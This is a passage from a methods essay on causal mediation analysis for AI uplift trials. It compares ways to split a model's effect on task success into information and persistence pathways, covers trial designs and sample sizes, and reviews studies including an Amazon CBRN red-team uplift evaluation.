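The estimate stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68, although the confidence interval includes zero once ρ falls below −0.49. The researchers were most concerned about political ideology, since conservative students might care more about order and also be more tolerant of the Klan. That would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect more negative than estimated, so ideology could not account for the negative estimate. In an uplift trial, diligence would also make ρ positive, but it would weaken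 the conclusion because the estimated indirect effect is positive.

The mediational E-value answers a similar question in terms of risk ratios. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The indirect risk ratio in the invented trial is 1.46, which gives an E-value of 2.3. An unmeasured trait could therefore explain away the whole indirect effect if its risk ratios with persistence and with success were both at least 2.3. This interpretation is approximate, because the calculation uses the trait's association with access among people who behave alike, not its association with persistence. That association can exist despite randomisation, because people who persist without a model's help may be more diligent than those who persist with it. Researchers usually state the E-value in terms of the mediator, here persistence, because that is easier to judge.

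In the earlier example, diligent people with access succeeded 2.8 times as often as others and persisted 1.8 times as often. Without access, they persisted three times as often. These associations are roughly as strong as the E-value requires, yet the calculation with ρ left an indirect effect of about 6 points for a trait this strong. The results differ because the E-value describes the worst case. A confounder weaker than the E-value cannot fully explain the effect, and a stronger one does not necessarily do so.

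Both tools cover unmeasured traits that affect the mediator and the outcome, as long as access does not change those traits. Neither covers learning from the model, and neither would reveal the error in the earlier example of people who learn by asking questions, where ρ is zero within each group but the mediation formula is still wrong.

### Bounds

Another approach is to drop a doubtful assumption and calculate every value of the effect that remains possible. Suppose we drop only cross-world independence from the assumptions for the invented trial. We still know that 60% of people would give up without access and 40% would persist. We also know that, with access, 10% would succeed if everyone gave up and 50% would succeed if everyone persisted. We do not know how these groups overlap.

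A person succeeds in the imagined situation Y(1, M(0)) in one of two ways:

- They would give up without access, and would succeed with access despite giving up. The overlap between a group of 60% and a group of 10% is at most 10% of all participants and can be zero.
- They would persist without access, and would succeed with access if they persisted. The overlap between 40% and 50% is at most 40% and can also be zero.

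The average of Y(1, M(0)) can therefore range from 0 to 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. Subtracting the control group's success rate of 0.15 gives an NDE between −0.15 and 0.35. The NIE, which is 0.38 minus the average of Y(1, M(0)), lies between −0.12 and 0.38. The estimates of 11 and 12 points are well inside these ranges, but both ranges include negative and positive values, so the data do not determine the sign of either effect.

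Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, show that this calculation gives the same bounds that Robins and Richardson published earlier. They compare these with bounds that assume only that the treatment was randomly assigned, and so also allow for unmeasured confounders such as diligence. With a single two-valued mediator, the second set of bounds is always at least as wide as the first. In the invented trial, the second set puts the NDE between −15 and 85 points.

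The paper's example is a trial of whether eating peanuts early in life prevents peanut allergy. Among 530 infants, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed the allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator was a ratio of antibodies in the blood, and the estimated direct effect was 6.6 percentage points. Without the assumption of cross-world independence, the range of possible direct effects was mostly positive but included zero. With randomisation as the only assumption, it ran from −32.2 to 41.3 points. These ranges do not include sampling error, and the authors warn that the usual bootstrap intervals for bounds may perform poorly in small samples.

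For learning, Breum and colleagues give a version of the narrower bounds that uses a measured treatment-induced confounder. In the earlier example where people succeeded only if they grasped a key point and kept trying, this version bounds the NDE between −28 and 12 points. That range includes the true values, 4 and −8 points, for the two populations that no trial could tell apart.

Researchers can narrow the bounds by adding an assumption they find credible. In the invented trial, one such assumption is that access never makes anyone give up who would otherwise have persisted. With this assumption, and without assuming cross-world independence, the NDE lies between −7 and 30 points instead of −15 and 35. The added assumption could be wrong, since some users may give up sooner when a model gives them bad advice.

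| Problem | ρ and the E-value | Bounds without cross-world independence | Bounds from randomisation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured trait, such as diligence | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Learning from the model | Not covered | Covered if measured | Covered |
| Trait that matters only across worlds | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Errors in recording behaviour | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

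### What a preregistered analysis should state

A researcher who chose the method after seeing the invented trial's results could attribute 33%, 42% or 52% of the uplift to behaviour. The lowest and highest figures come from the two orders of the split, and the middle one from the regression without interaction. Kelley and colleagues preregistered their design and main analyses. Farach and colleagues did not, but they list which decisions they made after seeing the data, including the mediation analysis. For an uplift trial, the plan should state at least the following:

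- **The effects and their order.** Stata's manual passes on a recommendation from Nguyen and colleagues. Researchers who take a direct effect for granted and ask whether there is also an indirect one should count the interaction as indirect, as the NDE and NIE do here. Those with no prior view can report both orders.
- **The mediator.** The plan should say how and when researchers will record the behaviour, using the same method in both groups and finishing before the outcome.
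- **The confounders.** It should list the characteristics to measure before assignment, those that will remain unmeasured, and those that access may change.
- **The models.** These include the interaction, the estimator and the treatment of participants who drop out or never start.
- **The scale.** Researchers should report the three average outcomes with confidence intervals, and give a proportion mediated only if the total effect is clearly different from zero.
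- **The sensitivity analysis.** The plan should name a measured trait, such as diligence, as the standard for judging ρ or the E-value.
- **The bounds.** Breum and colleagues recommend reporting the point estimate together with the bounds without cross-world independence and the bounds that allow unmeasured confounding.
- **The rule for drawing a conclusion.** For example, researchers might claim a behaviour pathway only if the interval for the NIE excludes zero and the estimate would stay positive with an unmeasured confounder as strong as diligence. They should also decide in advance what evidence of learning before the mediator was measured would lead them to withdraw the claim.

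## Other ways to define the split, and the safeguard question each answers

Nobody could deliberately bring about Y(1, M(0)) without a product like the nicotine-free cigarette. A developer would have to know how persistent Ana would have been without the model to make her exactly as persistent with it.

Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, conclude that natural effects cannot guide policy. In one of their examples, women on hormone therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so doctors detect more of their breast cancers. A natural indirect effect would measure how many of the extra diagnoses come from the extra screening. But a health service can only offer mammograms to a defined group of women, and cannot give each woman the screening she would have had if her treatment had been different.

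The size of an indirect effect also does not show how much harm a policy would prevent. According to *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, if half of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, blocking that variable does not necessarily prevent half of the resulting cases. In the invented trial, persistence accounts for 12 of the 23 points of uplift, or 52%. Uplift would fall to 5 points (a 78% cut) if everyone gave up, and to 20 points (a 13% cut) if everyone persisted.

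Defenders reply that natural effects describe a mechanism. Schuler and colleagues note that the purpose of these effects is to explain the total effect by dividing it. The blog post *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?* gives a hypothetical example. A single mutation causes a disease, and a scientist finds only a small indirect effect through one protein. The scientist then finds a clear indirect effect through another protein, designs a drug for that route and tests it in a randomised trial. The analysis helped the scientist find a route to target, even though nobody could split the mutation into parts.

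A developer might likewise find that little uplift runs through persistence and decide to work on filters before limits on coaching. This is a reasonable use of the estimate, but in the drug story the proof comes from the final trial, and the post's author doubts that natural effects would be strong evidence by themselves. Simpler results could suggest the same priority. Random assignment already shows how much access changes persistence on average, and if that change is small, the developer has a reason to work on something else first.

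Natural effects can inform an intervention, as the nicotine-free cigarette shows, so Naimi and colleagues also go too far in saying that they never can. They observe that people who explain how one might "freeze" a mediator end up adding another variable between the treatment and the mediator, and fixing that instead. For a language model, this variable could be whether the model encourages users to continue, which a developer can change.

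### If everyone persisted, or no one did

Naimi and colleagues recommend controlled direct effects instead. In the invented trial, these were 20 points if everyone persisted and 5 if everyone gave up.

The 20-point figure matters most to a developer worried about a well-organised group that will keep trying with or without a model. Access cannot make such a group more persistent, so the 23-point total effect, which includes a change in persistence, is the wrong figure for it. The 20-point figure is still an average for the trial's participants, and a real group might be more skilled.

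Controlled direct effects do not require cross-world independence. Researchers still have to measure the mediator-outcome confounders, but these can include ones that access changes. In the earlier example where people succeed only if they grasp a key point and keep trying, 60% grasp it with access and 40% without. If everyone persisted, access would therefore raise the success rate by 20 points in both of the populations that no trial could tell apart, although their natural direct effects are 4 and −8 points.

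Controlled direct effects measure how useful the model is at a given level of persistence. They have no matching indirect effect, so a developer can't use them to work out how much uplift comes from raising persistence.

### Drawing persistence at random

Interventional effects keep both pathways but replace each person's own M(0) or M(1) with a random draw. Let G(0) be a value drawn from the distribution of persistence without access, among people with the same baseline characteristics C, and let G(1) be the same with access. The effects are

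interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))],

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))].

In the invented trial, the indirect effect compares two lotteries among people who all have the model, one that makes 70% of them persist and one that makes 40% persist. The results are again 11 and 12 points, but they no longer depend on cross-world independence.

Researchers can also estimate these effects when they have measured a treatment-induced confounder such as learning. In the key-point example, 56% of people persist with access and 44% without. With access, 60% grasp the point, so the lotteries would produce success rates of 0.60 × 0.56 = 33.6% and 0.60 × 0.44 = 26.4%. In both populations, the indirect effect is 7.2 points and the direct effect is 8.8 points.

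However, the actual success rate with access is 48%, not 33.6%, because people who grasp the point are more likely to persist, and the lottery breaks this link. The two effects add up to the total effect of 16 points here, but they may not in other cases.

Miles (2022) found in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that the interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when no individual's result changes because access changed their mediator. This is a more serious problem, because an indirect effect should be zero in that case, as the natural indirect effect always is.

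To see why, suppose that half of the participants are copiers and half are triers. Copiers always succeed with the model, because copying its answer is enough, and always fail without it. Access raises the share of copiers who persist from 10% to 90%, but this doesn't affect their results. Triers succeed if and only if they persist. The same 90% of triers persist with or without access, so nobody in either group succeeds because access made them persist.

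Across all participants, access raises persistence from 50% to 90%. If everyone had the model and a lottery made 90% persist, all the copiers and 90% of the triers would succeed, for an overall success rate of 95%. If the lottery made only 50% persist, all the copiers and half of the triers would succeed, for a rate of 75%. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 20 points, although the true mediated effect is zero for everyone. The difference arises because access changes only the copiers' persistence, while the lottery also changes the persistence of the triers, who need it to succeed.

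If researchers could identify copiers before the trial, they would run the lottery separately for each type and get the right answer. In Miles's example, the types can be identified only from a treatment-induced confounder, and the interventional effect can be arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction even though the treatment changes no one's outcome through the mediator.

Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who had anticipated this objection and expected such a result only in extremely unusual settings, where the people whose mediator changes are entirely different from the people whose outcome depends on it. But Miles shows that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even when some people do have a mediated effect and all such effects are in the same direction. In an uplift trial, it is easy to imagine the two groups overlapping only partly, since the people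 most swayed by encouragement may not be those who gain most from trying again.

In data on HIV patients in Nigeria, the estimated interventional effect of one drug regimen rather than another, through how reliably patients took their pills, was a rise of 0.14 percentage points in treatment failure, which was not statistically significant. Miles explains that even if we knew the interventional effect was exactly 0.14 points, this would not show that pill-taking mediated the regimen's effect in any patient.

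According to Miles, the problem is also solved under the condition that access adds the same average amount at every level of the mediator. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*, report a counterexample for cases with a treatment-induced confounder. They show that under this condition researchers can instead calculate the natural indirect effect by subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect. The invented trial does not meet the condition, so the subtraction would give 18 points or 3, depending on which controlled direct effect we used.

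Interventional effects suit questions about groups, such as how many users of a model would succeed if they were only as persistent overall as people with the internet. They fit individual safeguards less well. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that anyone would carry out the random assignment that defines these effects, and a developer has no obvious reason to assign users' persistence at random.

### A component that informs and a component that coaches

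In 2010, James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed splitting the treatment instead of manipulating the mediator. Suppose a model has one component that supplies information and another that coaches users by planning their work and encouraging them. Let Yₛ(i, b) be a person's result, where i shows whether they get the information and b whether they get the coaching. The separable effects are

separable direct effect = E[Yₛ(1, 0) − Yₛ(0, 0)],

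separable indirect effect = E[Yₛ(1, 1) − Yₛ(1, 0)].

Here Yₛ(1, 0) is the result of using a model that informs but does not coach. The separable effects equal the natural ones if two isolation conditions hold for every person:

- Coaching affects success only by changing persistence.
- Information does not affect persistence.

Under these conditions, giving Ana only the information would leave her persistence the same as it would be without the model, so Yₛ(1, 0) equals Y(1, M(0)).

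A trial of the separate components could check whether the conditions hold on average, but not whether they hold for each person. Chen and Lin prove that if the conditions hold only on average, the separable indirect effect can be non-zero even when nobody has a mediated effect. They conclude that researchers have to choose between assumptions they can test and an effect that is certain to be mediated. Testability probably matters more to a developer, because it is useful to know what removing the coaching would do, even if some of the effect turns out not to run through persistence.

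The conditions fail when one component acts through both pathways, for example when learning that a step is worth retrying makes Ana persist. Yₛ(1, 0) is still the result of a model that informs without coaching, but it no longer equals Y(1, M(0)), because Ana persists longer than she would have without the model.

In the key-point example, suppose that everything people learn from the model comes from its information component. Persistence depends only on whether people grasp the key point, so in both populations the separable direct effect is the full 16 points and the separable indirect effect is zero. Chen and Lin think this fails to capture the indirect effect, because some of the 16 points depend on persistence that results from learning. But a filter that removed the information would remove all 16 points, so the separable effect is the better guide to that safeguard.

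Coaching can also teach, because a model that talks someone through a setback may have to explain what went wrong. Removing the coaching would then remove content too. Researchers could count this learning as part of the information, as part of the coaching or as a third component. Chen and Lin illustrate the last option by dividing prenatal care into help with smoking, prevention of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition in pregnancy) and all other care. Reinterpreting an earlier analysis, they attribute a 0.7% reduction in the odds of premature birth to help with smoking and a 54.3% reduction to all other care. Prevention of pre-eclampsia had no clear effect. These figures depend on the assumption that the three kinds of care work separately, and nobody tested them separately.

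If a clean split is impossible, the usual estimate may still give a lower limit. *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis* covers the case of an unrecorded component that the treatment makes more likely but does not guarantee. Suppose this component is having the correct instructions, which 80% of people have with access and 25% have without. If access affects success only through the instructions and persistence, the natural direct effect of 11 points is 55% of the instructions' own effect, so their own effect is 20 points. The calculation also requires that, within each group, people with the correct instructions be no more persistent than the others. That is doubtful, because people with good instructions have more reason to continue.

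### Natural effects as mixtures

Nabi and Benkeser's September 2026 paper keeps the natural effects but rewrites them within a single world. To do this, they use the trait mentioned earlier that determines what a person's mediator would be without treatment, which they call a susceptibility marker. In one of their examples, vaccination, the marker would show who would catch the infection if unvaccinated.

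Their conditions rule out persistence as the mediator, because access can cause it, but we can code the mediator as giving up instead. Everyone with the marker would then give up without access, and nobody without the marker would give up in either group. In the invented trial, 60% of participants would have the marker. The natural direct effect becomes a mixture of two controlled direct effects:

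NDE = 0.60 × (effect of access on people with the marker if they give up) + 0.40 × (effect of access on people without it if they persist).

If the marker does not otherwise affect success, these effects are 5 and 20 points, and the mixture is 11. The indirect effect comes entirely from people with the marker. Access stops half of them from giving up, which raises their success rate by 20 points and the overall rate by 12.

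This makes the natural effects easier to understand, because each part describes an identifiable kind of person in one situation. They are still hard to estimate. No known trait predicts with certainty who will give up, and the conditions exclude anyone who gives up because the model misled them. The assumption that the marker does not otherwise affect success also fails in the earlier example of people who learn by asking questions, because those most likely to give up without the model gained most from it. Researchers could check several of these conditions if they could observe the marker. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that the assumptions are plausible in most settings.

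### What a filter would change

The natural direct effect may not equal the uplift that a content filter would remove, because a filter may also change behaviour. Users who meet refusals may give up or look elsewhere. Suppose that a filter in the invented trial removes everything useful, so that people succeed at the same rates as they would without access, 30% if they persist and 5% if they give up. The filter's effect then depends on how many people still persist.

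| Persistence with the filtered model | Success | Reduction from 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as with the full model | 22.5% | 15.5 points |
| 40%, as without access | 15% | 23 points |
| 20%, because refusals discourage users | 10% | 28 points |

None of these reductions equals the natural direct effect of 11 points. Even if the filter leaves persistence unchanged, it removes information from people the model has made more persistent, while the natural direct effect measures the effect of adding information for people who are only as persistent as they would be without the model. The 15.5-point reduction is the direct effect calculated in the reverse order, with behaviour changed before information.

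A trial that randomly assigns people to a filtered or an unfiltered model would measure the filter's effect directly, including any change in persistence, without assumptions about the mediator. Adding an internet-only group would show how much uplift remains with the filter in place. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar comparison in health research, between no programme and one modified so that it no longer targets a particular mediator.

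Different decisions therefore call for different quantities:

| What a developer wants to know | Quantity | Invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the model help people who will persist anyway? | Controlled direct effect | 20 points |
| What would a model that informs but does not coach add? | Separable direct effect | 11 points, if the isolation conditions hold |
| How much success would disappear if users were only as persistent overall as the internet group? | Interventional indirect effect | 12 points |
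| How much uplift came from changes in each user's own persistence? | Natural indirect effect | 12 points |
| How much does a particular filter reduce success? | Difference between filtered and unfiltered groups | Needs a new trial |

A split could still add information to a trial of a filter, because filters can produce the same reduction in different ways. If success fell from 38% to 15% in the trial, the filter might have removed all the useful information and returned persistence to 40%, as in the table above. Or it might have blocked nothing useful but annoyed so many people that only 12.5% persisted. Success among people determined to persist would fall from 50% to 30% in the first case and stay at 50% in the second.

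To tell these cases apart, researchers need the filter's controlled direct effect among people who persist. They would have to record persistence and its confounders, but would not need to estimate natural effects or assume cross-world independence. Natural effects are more useful before there is a filter to test. A developer could then use the 15.5 points as a rough forecast for a complete filter that leaves persistence unchanged, and check that forecast once the filter is ready.

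## Trial arms that vary content and behaviour separately

In an ordinary uplift trial, researchers randomise access to the model and then record how long people persist. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) argue in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that merely measuring an intermediate variable "breaks" an experiment, because it brings in data that nobody randomised. Researchers can avoid some of the resulting assumptions by also trying to randomise persistence, or by putting the model's information and its coaching in separate arms.

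### Assigning persistence as well as access

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, compare four designs that intervene on the mediator.

In the **parallel design**, researchers randomly split participants between two experiments. One is an ordinary uplift trial. In the other, researchers assign both access and persistence, for example by telling some people to work for the full eight weeks and others to stop after their first failure. Together, the experiments give the total effect and the controlled direct effects, but not the average of Y(1, M(0)), because they do not show how people who would persist without the model differ from the rest.

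To fill this gap, Imai and colleagues assume that access helps each person equally whether they persist or give up. The indirect effect is then the total effect minus the average controlled direct effect. Researchers can check this assumption only on average, so the check can pass when the assumption is false. Suppose that half of the participants persist only with the model and the other half only without it, and that in either condition each participant succeeds if they behave as they naturally would in that condition and fails otherwise. The check would pass and the formula would give an indirect effect of zero, although the true effect is 100 percentage points.

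The invented trial would fail the check, and the formula would give anything from 3 to 18 points, depending on how many people the researchers had told to persist. Without the assumption, the parallel design gives the earlier range of −12 to 38 points, compared with −62 to 38 for an ordinary trial. Imai and colleagues show that, when both variables have two values, an ordinary trial can never reveal the sign of the indirect effect without further assumptions, although the parallel design sometimes can.

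In the discussion printed with the paper, Guanglei Hong suggests assigning persistence by a lottery whose odds match how often similar people persist in the ordinary trial. This avoids assuming that access helps equally at every level of persistence. But a lottery gives an interventional effect, which equals the natural effect only under assumptions such as cross-world independence.

The **crossover design** is the two-round experiment described earlier as a direct test of cross-world independence. Ana works first without the model and then with it, and in the second round researchers hold her persistence at its first-round level. If the first round did not affect the second, her second result would be Y(1, M(0)). Comparing such results with those of people who began with the model would give the natural indirect effect.

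Researchers could test whether people carry over what they learned in the first round by letting some participants do the second round with the model and no limit on persistence. In the invented trial, about 38% of them should succeed if nothing carries over, and a higher rate would suggest that the first round had helped. Using a new task of equal difficulty would reduce carryover, but participants would still keep the general laboratory skills they had gained.

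The paper's most convincing example avoids carry-over by changing documents instead of people. Researchers could collect real résumés from Black job applicants, then send the originals to some employers and copies with white-sounding names to others. Each résumé would keep the applicant's actual qualifications, and no employer would see it twice. Fabrizia Mealli, another contributor to the discussion, thinks the designs work best in cases like this, where the manipulation does not involve people directly.

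If researchers cannot set persistence, they can try to influence it with reminders or payments. In the **parallel encouragement design**, they randomly encourage some people to persist, discourage others and leave the rest alone. In the **crossover encouragement design**, they encourage people in the second round to repeat their earlier behaviour. Both designs require that encouragement affect success only through persistence and never have the opposite of its intended effect.

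| Design | What researchers randomise | Main assumptions beyond randomisation | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Access; in a second experiment, access and persistence | Assigned persistence works like chosen persistence; access helps each person equally at every level of persistence | Average indirect effect, or a range without the assumption of equal help |
| Crossover | Order of the two conditions | Holding persistence fixed has no other effect; no carry-over | Average indirect effect |
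| Parallel encouragement | Access and encouragement | Encouragement works only through persistence and never backfires | A range, including one for people who respond to encouragement |
| Crossover encouragement | Order of the conditions, then encouragement | The same, and no carry-over | Average indirect effect for people whose persistence encouragement can change |

In a simulation based on an experiment about news coverage and anxiety, the true indirect effect was 0.30. The range of possible values was −0.18 to 0.83 with an ordinary experiment, 0.09 to 0.69 with the parallel design, and 0.03 to 0.72 with the parallel encouragement design. The encouragement design's weaker control over the mediator therefore reduced precision only slightly in this example, although these ranges leave out sampling error.

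A more serious difficulty is that an intervention on one behaviour usually changes others. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that even experiments cannot overcome some threats to conclusions about mediators. In the discussion of the 2013 paper, Bullock and Green explain that it is hard to manipulate one mediator without inadvertently manipulating others. For example, paying participants to continue might also make them work more carefully, and researchers would then attribute the benefit of that care to persistence. Participants who are forced to continue may make little effort.

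Bullock and Green prefer to measure how a treatment changes possible mediators and, separately, the average effect of changing those mediators. This works well for learning whether persistence matters at all. It does not split uplift into content and behaviour pathways, because the indirect effect can be negative even when both averages are positive, as in the mediator paradox.

### Four versions of assistance

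In the same discussion, Vanessa Didelez describes another type of experiment, which researchers can use when a treatment has separable parts. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, for example, patients on the placebo develop the expectations they would have on the drug, although nobody sets those expectations directly. An uplift trial could separate the model's information from its coaching, as in the theory of separable effects, and let participants decide how long to persist.

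The trial would have four arms, all with internet access:

- **Internet only:** no help from a model.
- **Static answers:** information from the model, without conversation or encouragement.
- **Coaching only:** help with planning and encouragement, without information about the subject.
- **Full model:** ordinary conversation, with both information and coaching.

If the separation were perfect, the arms would reproduce the four averages in the invented trial.

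| Arm | Outcome it represents | Persistence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Y(0, M(0)) | 40% | 15% |
| Static answers | Y(1, M(0)) | 40% | 26% |
| Coaching only | Y(0, M(1)) | 70% | 22.5% |
| Full model | Y(1, M(1)) | 70% | 38% |

Comparing the static-answers arm with the internet-only arm would give the natural direct effect, and comparing the full-model arm with the static-answers arm would give the natural indirect effect. With the coaching arm, researchers could also measure the interaction. They would not need to compare people who chose to persist with people who chose to give up, a comparison that, as noted earlier, is confounded by diligence.

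As with separable effects in general, these differences would equal the natural effects only if the separation were clean. Didelez notes that the approach also does not reveal Y(1, M(0)) when the treatment changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, which here is learning.

Researchers have varied features of AI conversations in this way before. *Just the facts* examined why talking with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory weakens people's belief in it. The experiment used eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people who believed such theories, and most of the changes did not remove the effect.

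### Making the static arm

A static arm has to provide as much information as a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with 200-word messages by the same models. Conversation with GPT-4o changed British adults' political opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than a message from the same model did, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

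These differences may reflect more than the value of interaction, because a conversation can also contain many more facts than a short message. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised information, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that strategies with more claims tended to persuade more people. Persuasion is a different outcome from success at a task, but an uplift trial with a short static message would have the same problem and would probably underestimate the content pathway.

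There are at least three ways to make a fuller static arm:

| Version | What participants receive | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared answers | A document compiled from the model's answers to likely questions | Answers to their own questions and mistakes |
| Matched transcript | The conversation of a similar person in the full-model arm | A close fit between the advice and their own work |
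| Single replies | An answer to each question they ask, with no memory or encouragement | A clean separation of information from behaviour |

**Prepared answers** are the simplest to run, because everyone gets the same document and experts can remove encouragement beforehand. They could make content look less useful than it is, because Ana cannot describe a failed experiment and get a response. They could also make it look more useful, because a well-organised document may contain information she would never have thought to ask for.

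**A matched transcript** contains a realistic amount of information and includes the model's mistakes. Researchers would match participants on skill, technical knowledge and other characteristics measured before the trial, and edit out the encouragement. But the person who produced the transcript had the full model and may have persisted because of it, so the transcript may contain advice that Ana would never have reached alone. Researchers could give Ana the transcript in stages as she works. They would also have to wait for the original conversation, which leaves time for other conditions to change.

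**Single replies** keep the information relevant to each person's work and are closest to a product that a developer could release. However, people who ask better questions get better information, and a useful reply may encourage Ana to continue. Single replies probably suit researchers who want to know the effect of a model without coaching. A staged transcript is better for estimating the natural direct effect, but it takes more preparation.

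### Making the coaching arm

Coaching can also teach, so the coach should not even tell Ana which step to do first. The coach can instead ask her what she will do next, when she will do it and what she will do if it fails. The coach can also remind her of her answers and encourage her to continue.

*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful design, comparing five chatbots that help people set goals. One asked two fixed questions, and another guided people step by step with a script and no language model. The other three used a language model to add suggestions, personalised feedback, or both. For an uplift trial, the scripted guide is the safest starting point because researchers can read every sentence in advance. Suggestions and feedback might be more motivating, but if a language model writes them, they could include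 technical advice.

A script may also encourage users less effectively than the full model does. Suppose it raises persistence to 55% instead of 70%. Success would then be 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 18.75%, so coaching would appear to add 3.75 percentage points when the full model's coaching adds 7.5. Researchers therefore need to compare persistence in the coaching arm with persistence in the full-model arm.

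### Checking that the arms isolate the pathways

In the invented trial, the static answers isolate the content pathway only if persistence stays at 40%, the same as in the internet group. Suppose the answers explain which failures are worth retrying, and persistence rises to 55%. Success in the static arm would then be 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 32%. The content pathway would appear to be 17 points instead of 11, leaving only 6 points for behaviour.

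Finding no significant difference in persistence is not enough to show that it stayed the same, because random error could hide a real change. With 234 people per arm, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 9 points either side of the estimate, and an undetected rise of 9 points would add about 3.6 points to the content pathway. Researchers should state in advance how large a change they would tolerate and test whether the data rule out anything larger. To show that persistence changed by less than 5 points in either direction, with 80% power when there is no true difference, they would need about 1,650 people per arm. For a tolerance of 10 points, they would need a little over 400.

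Even an exact match at 40% would show isolation only on average. Static answers might encourage some participants who would have given up and discourage an equal number who would have persisted. Researchers can look for this by comparing persistence between arms within groups defined before the trial, such as skilled and unskilled users of AI.

The coaching arm needs its own check for leaked information. The blind grading of gathered instructions suggested earlier would work, and the grades should be no better than the internet group's. A later knowledge test would be harder to interpret, because people who keep working may learn more even if the coach gives them no information.

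### The number of participants

A split takes many more people than a total effect, because each pathway is smaller than the total. For success rates p₀ and p₁, the approximate number of people needed in each of two equal arms is

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The number 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the assumed size.

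| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and internet: total effect | 38% and 15% | 54 |
| Static answers and internet: content pathway | 26% and 15% | 208 |
| Full model and static answers: behaviour pathway | 38% and 26% | 234 |
| Coaching and internet: coaching alone | 22.5% and 15% | 422 |
| All four arms: interaction | – | About 2,830 |

A trial of the total effect would need 108 people. Adding a static arm and enlarging each group to 234 would raise this to 702. A trial that could also detect the effect of coaching alone would need about 1,310 people, with 422 in each of the internet and coaching arms and 234 in each of the others. These figures do not allow for dropout or for testing several differences at once. Active Site's much smaller trial cost $1.9 million, so a laboratory trial of this size would be very expensive. A trial using computer-based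 tasks would be more realistic.

In the discussion of Imai and colleagues' paper, Theis Lange asked whether a researcher with 100 participants would learn more from a single experiment or a parallel design if the assumptions of both held. Jeffrey Albert pointed out that an ordinary trial offers a mediation analysis "for the same price", although with stronger assumptions. For uplift, the choice should depend on what a developer will do with the answer. A few hundred extra participants may be worthwhile if the result will decide whether to restrict coaching, but they are harder to justify if the developer already plans to test a particular filter.

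Researchers could first run a smaller trial that measures only persistence, which would need about 40 people per arm to detect a rise from 40% to 70%. If even the full model did not noticeably raise persistence, a large trial to measure its effect through persistence would be a poor use of money.

### Amazon's study of creating and revising plans

Amazon has divided uplift in another way, using several groups. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a study of 527 "red teams" who played attackers and wrote plans in fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Participants had little or no training in the relevant science and used either an unreleased model or ordinary internet search.

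| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours | Size in each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Internet | Revises the plan with the model | 43–45 |
| Control only | Internet | Does not take part | 42–47 |
| Treatment only | Model | Does not take part | 35–49 |

Experts rated the plans without knowing whether a participant had used the model. Technical experts judged features such as accuracy and completeness, while operational experts judged whether an attacker could carry out the plans. "Generative uplift" is the difference between first-day plans written with the model and those written without it. "Revisionist uplift" is the change in the crossover group's plans from the first day to the second.

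Amazon counted uplift as material if a rating rose by at least 10% of its scale and the increase was statistically significant in both comparisons. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Chemical plans received higher operational ratings after participants revised them with the model, but showed no technical uplift. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. After Amazon changed the model's training and updated its content moderation, the results of a new test were below the thresholds.

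The study varied whether people received the model's help when creating a plan or when revising one. The model could supply both information and coaching at either stage, so the comparison does not separate content from behaviour. The distinction still matters because a person who already has a plan may need different help from someone starting with nothing.

Another weakness of the revision comparison is that no group revised its plan without the model. Participants in the crossover group had four more hours and a fresh look at their work, either of which could improve a plan. They might also have been tired of the task. A group that revised with only the internet would have let researchers separate the model's contribution from these effects.

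The crossover group resembles the crossover design of Imai and colleagues, but Amazon did not hold any behaviour, such as time spent on each part of the plan, at its first-day level when participants received the model. It would have had to do so to observe Y(1, M(0)). Fixed sessions also left little room for persistence to vary, and facilitators checked on participants and reviewed whether their plans were complete.

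There is also some doubt about whether Gupta and colleagues assigned participants at random. They call the study a randomised trial in a table, but their description of the procedure mentions only an attempt to balance earlier experience with language models across the groups. If they did not randomise, differences in motivation or ability could affect the generative comparison. The revision comparison would be less vulnerable because it follows the same people.

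### A chatbot, a questionnaire and no support

A trial of career goals comes closer to separating the parts of an AI system's help. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to a chatbot, a written questionnaire or no support. The chatbot, Leon, was built on Claude Sonnet and discussed people's background, interests and priorities before helping them choose three goals. The questionnaire covered similar topics in a fixed form. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale.

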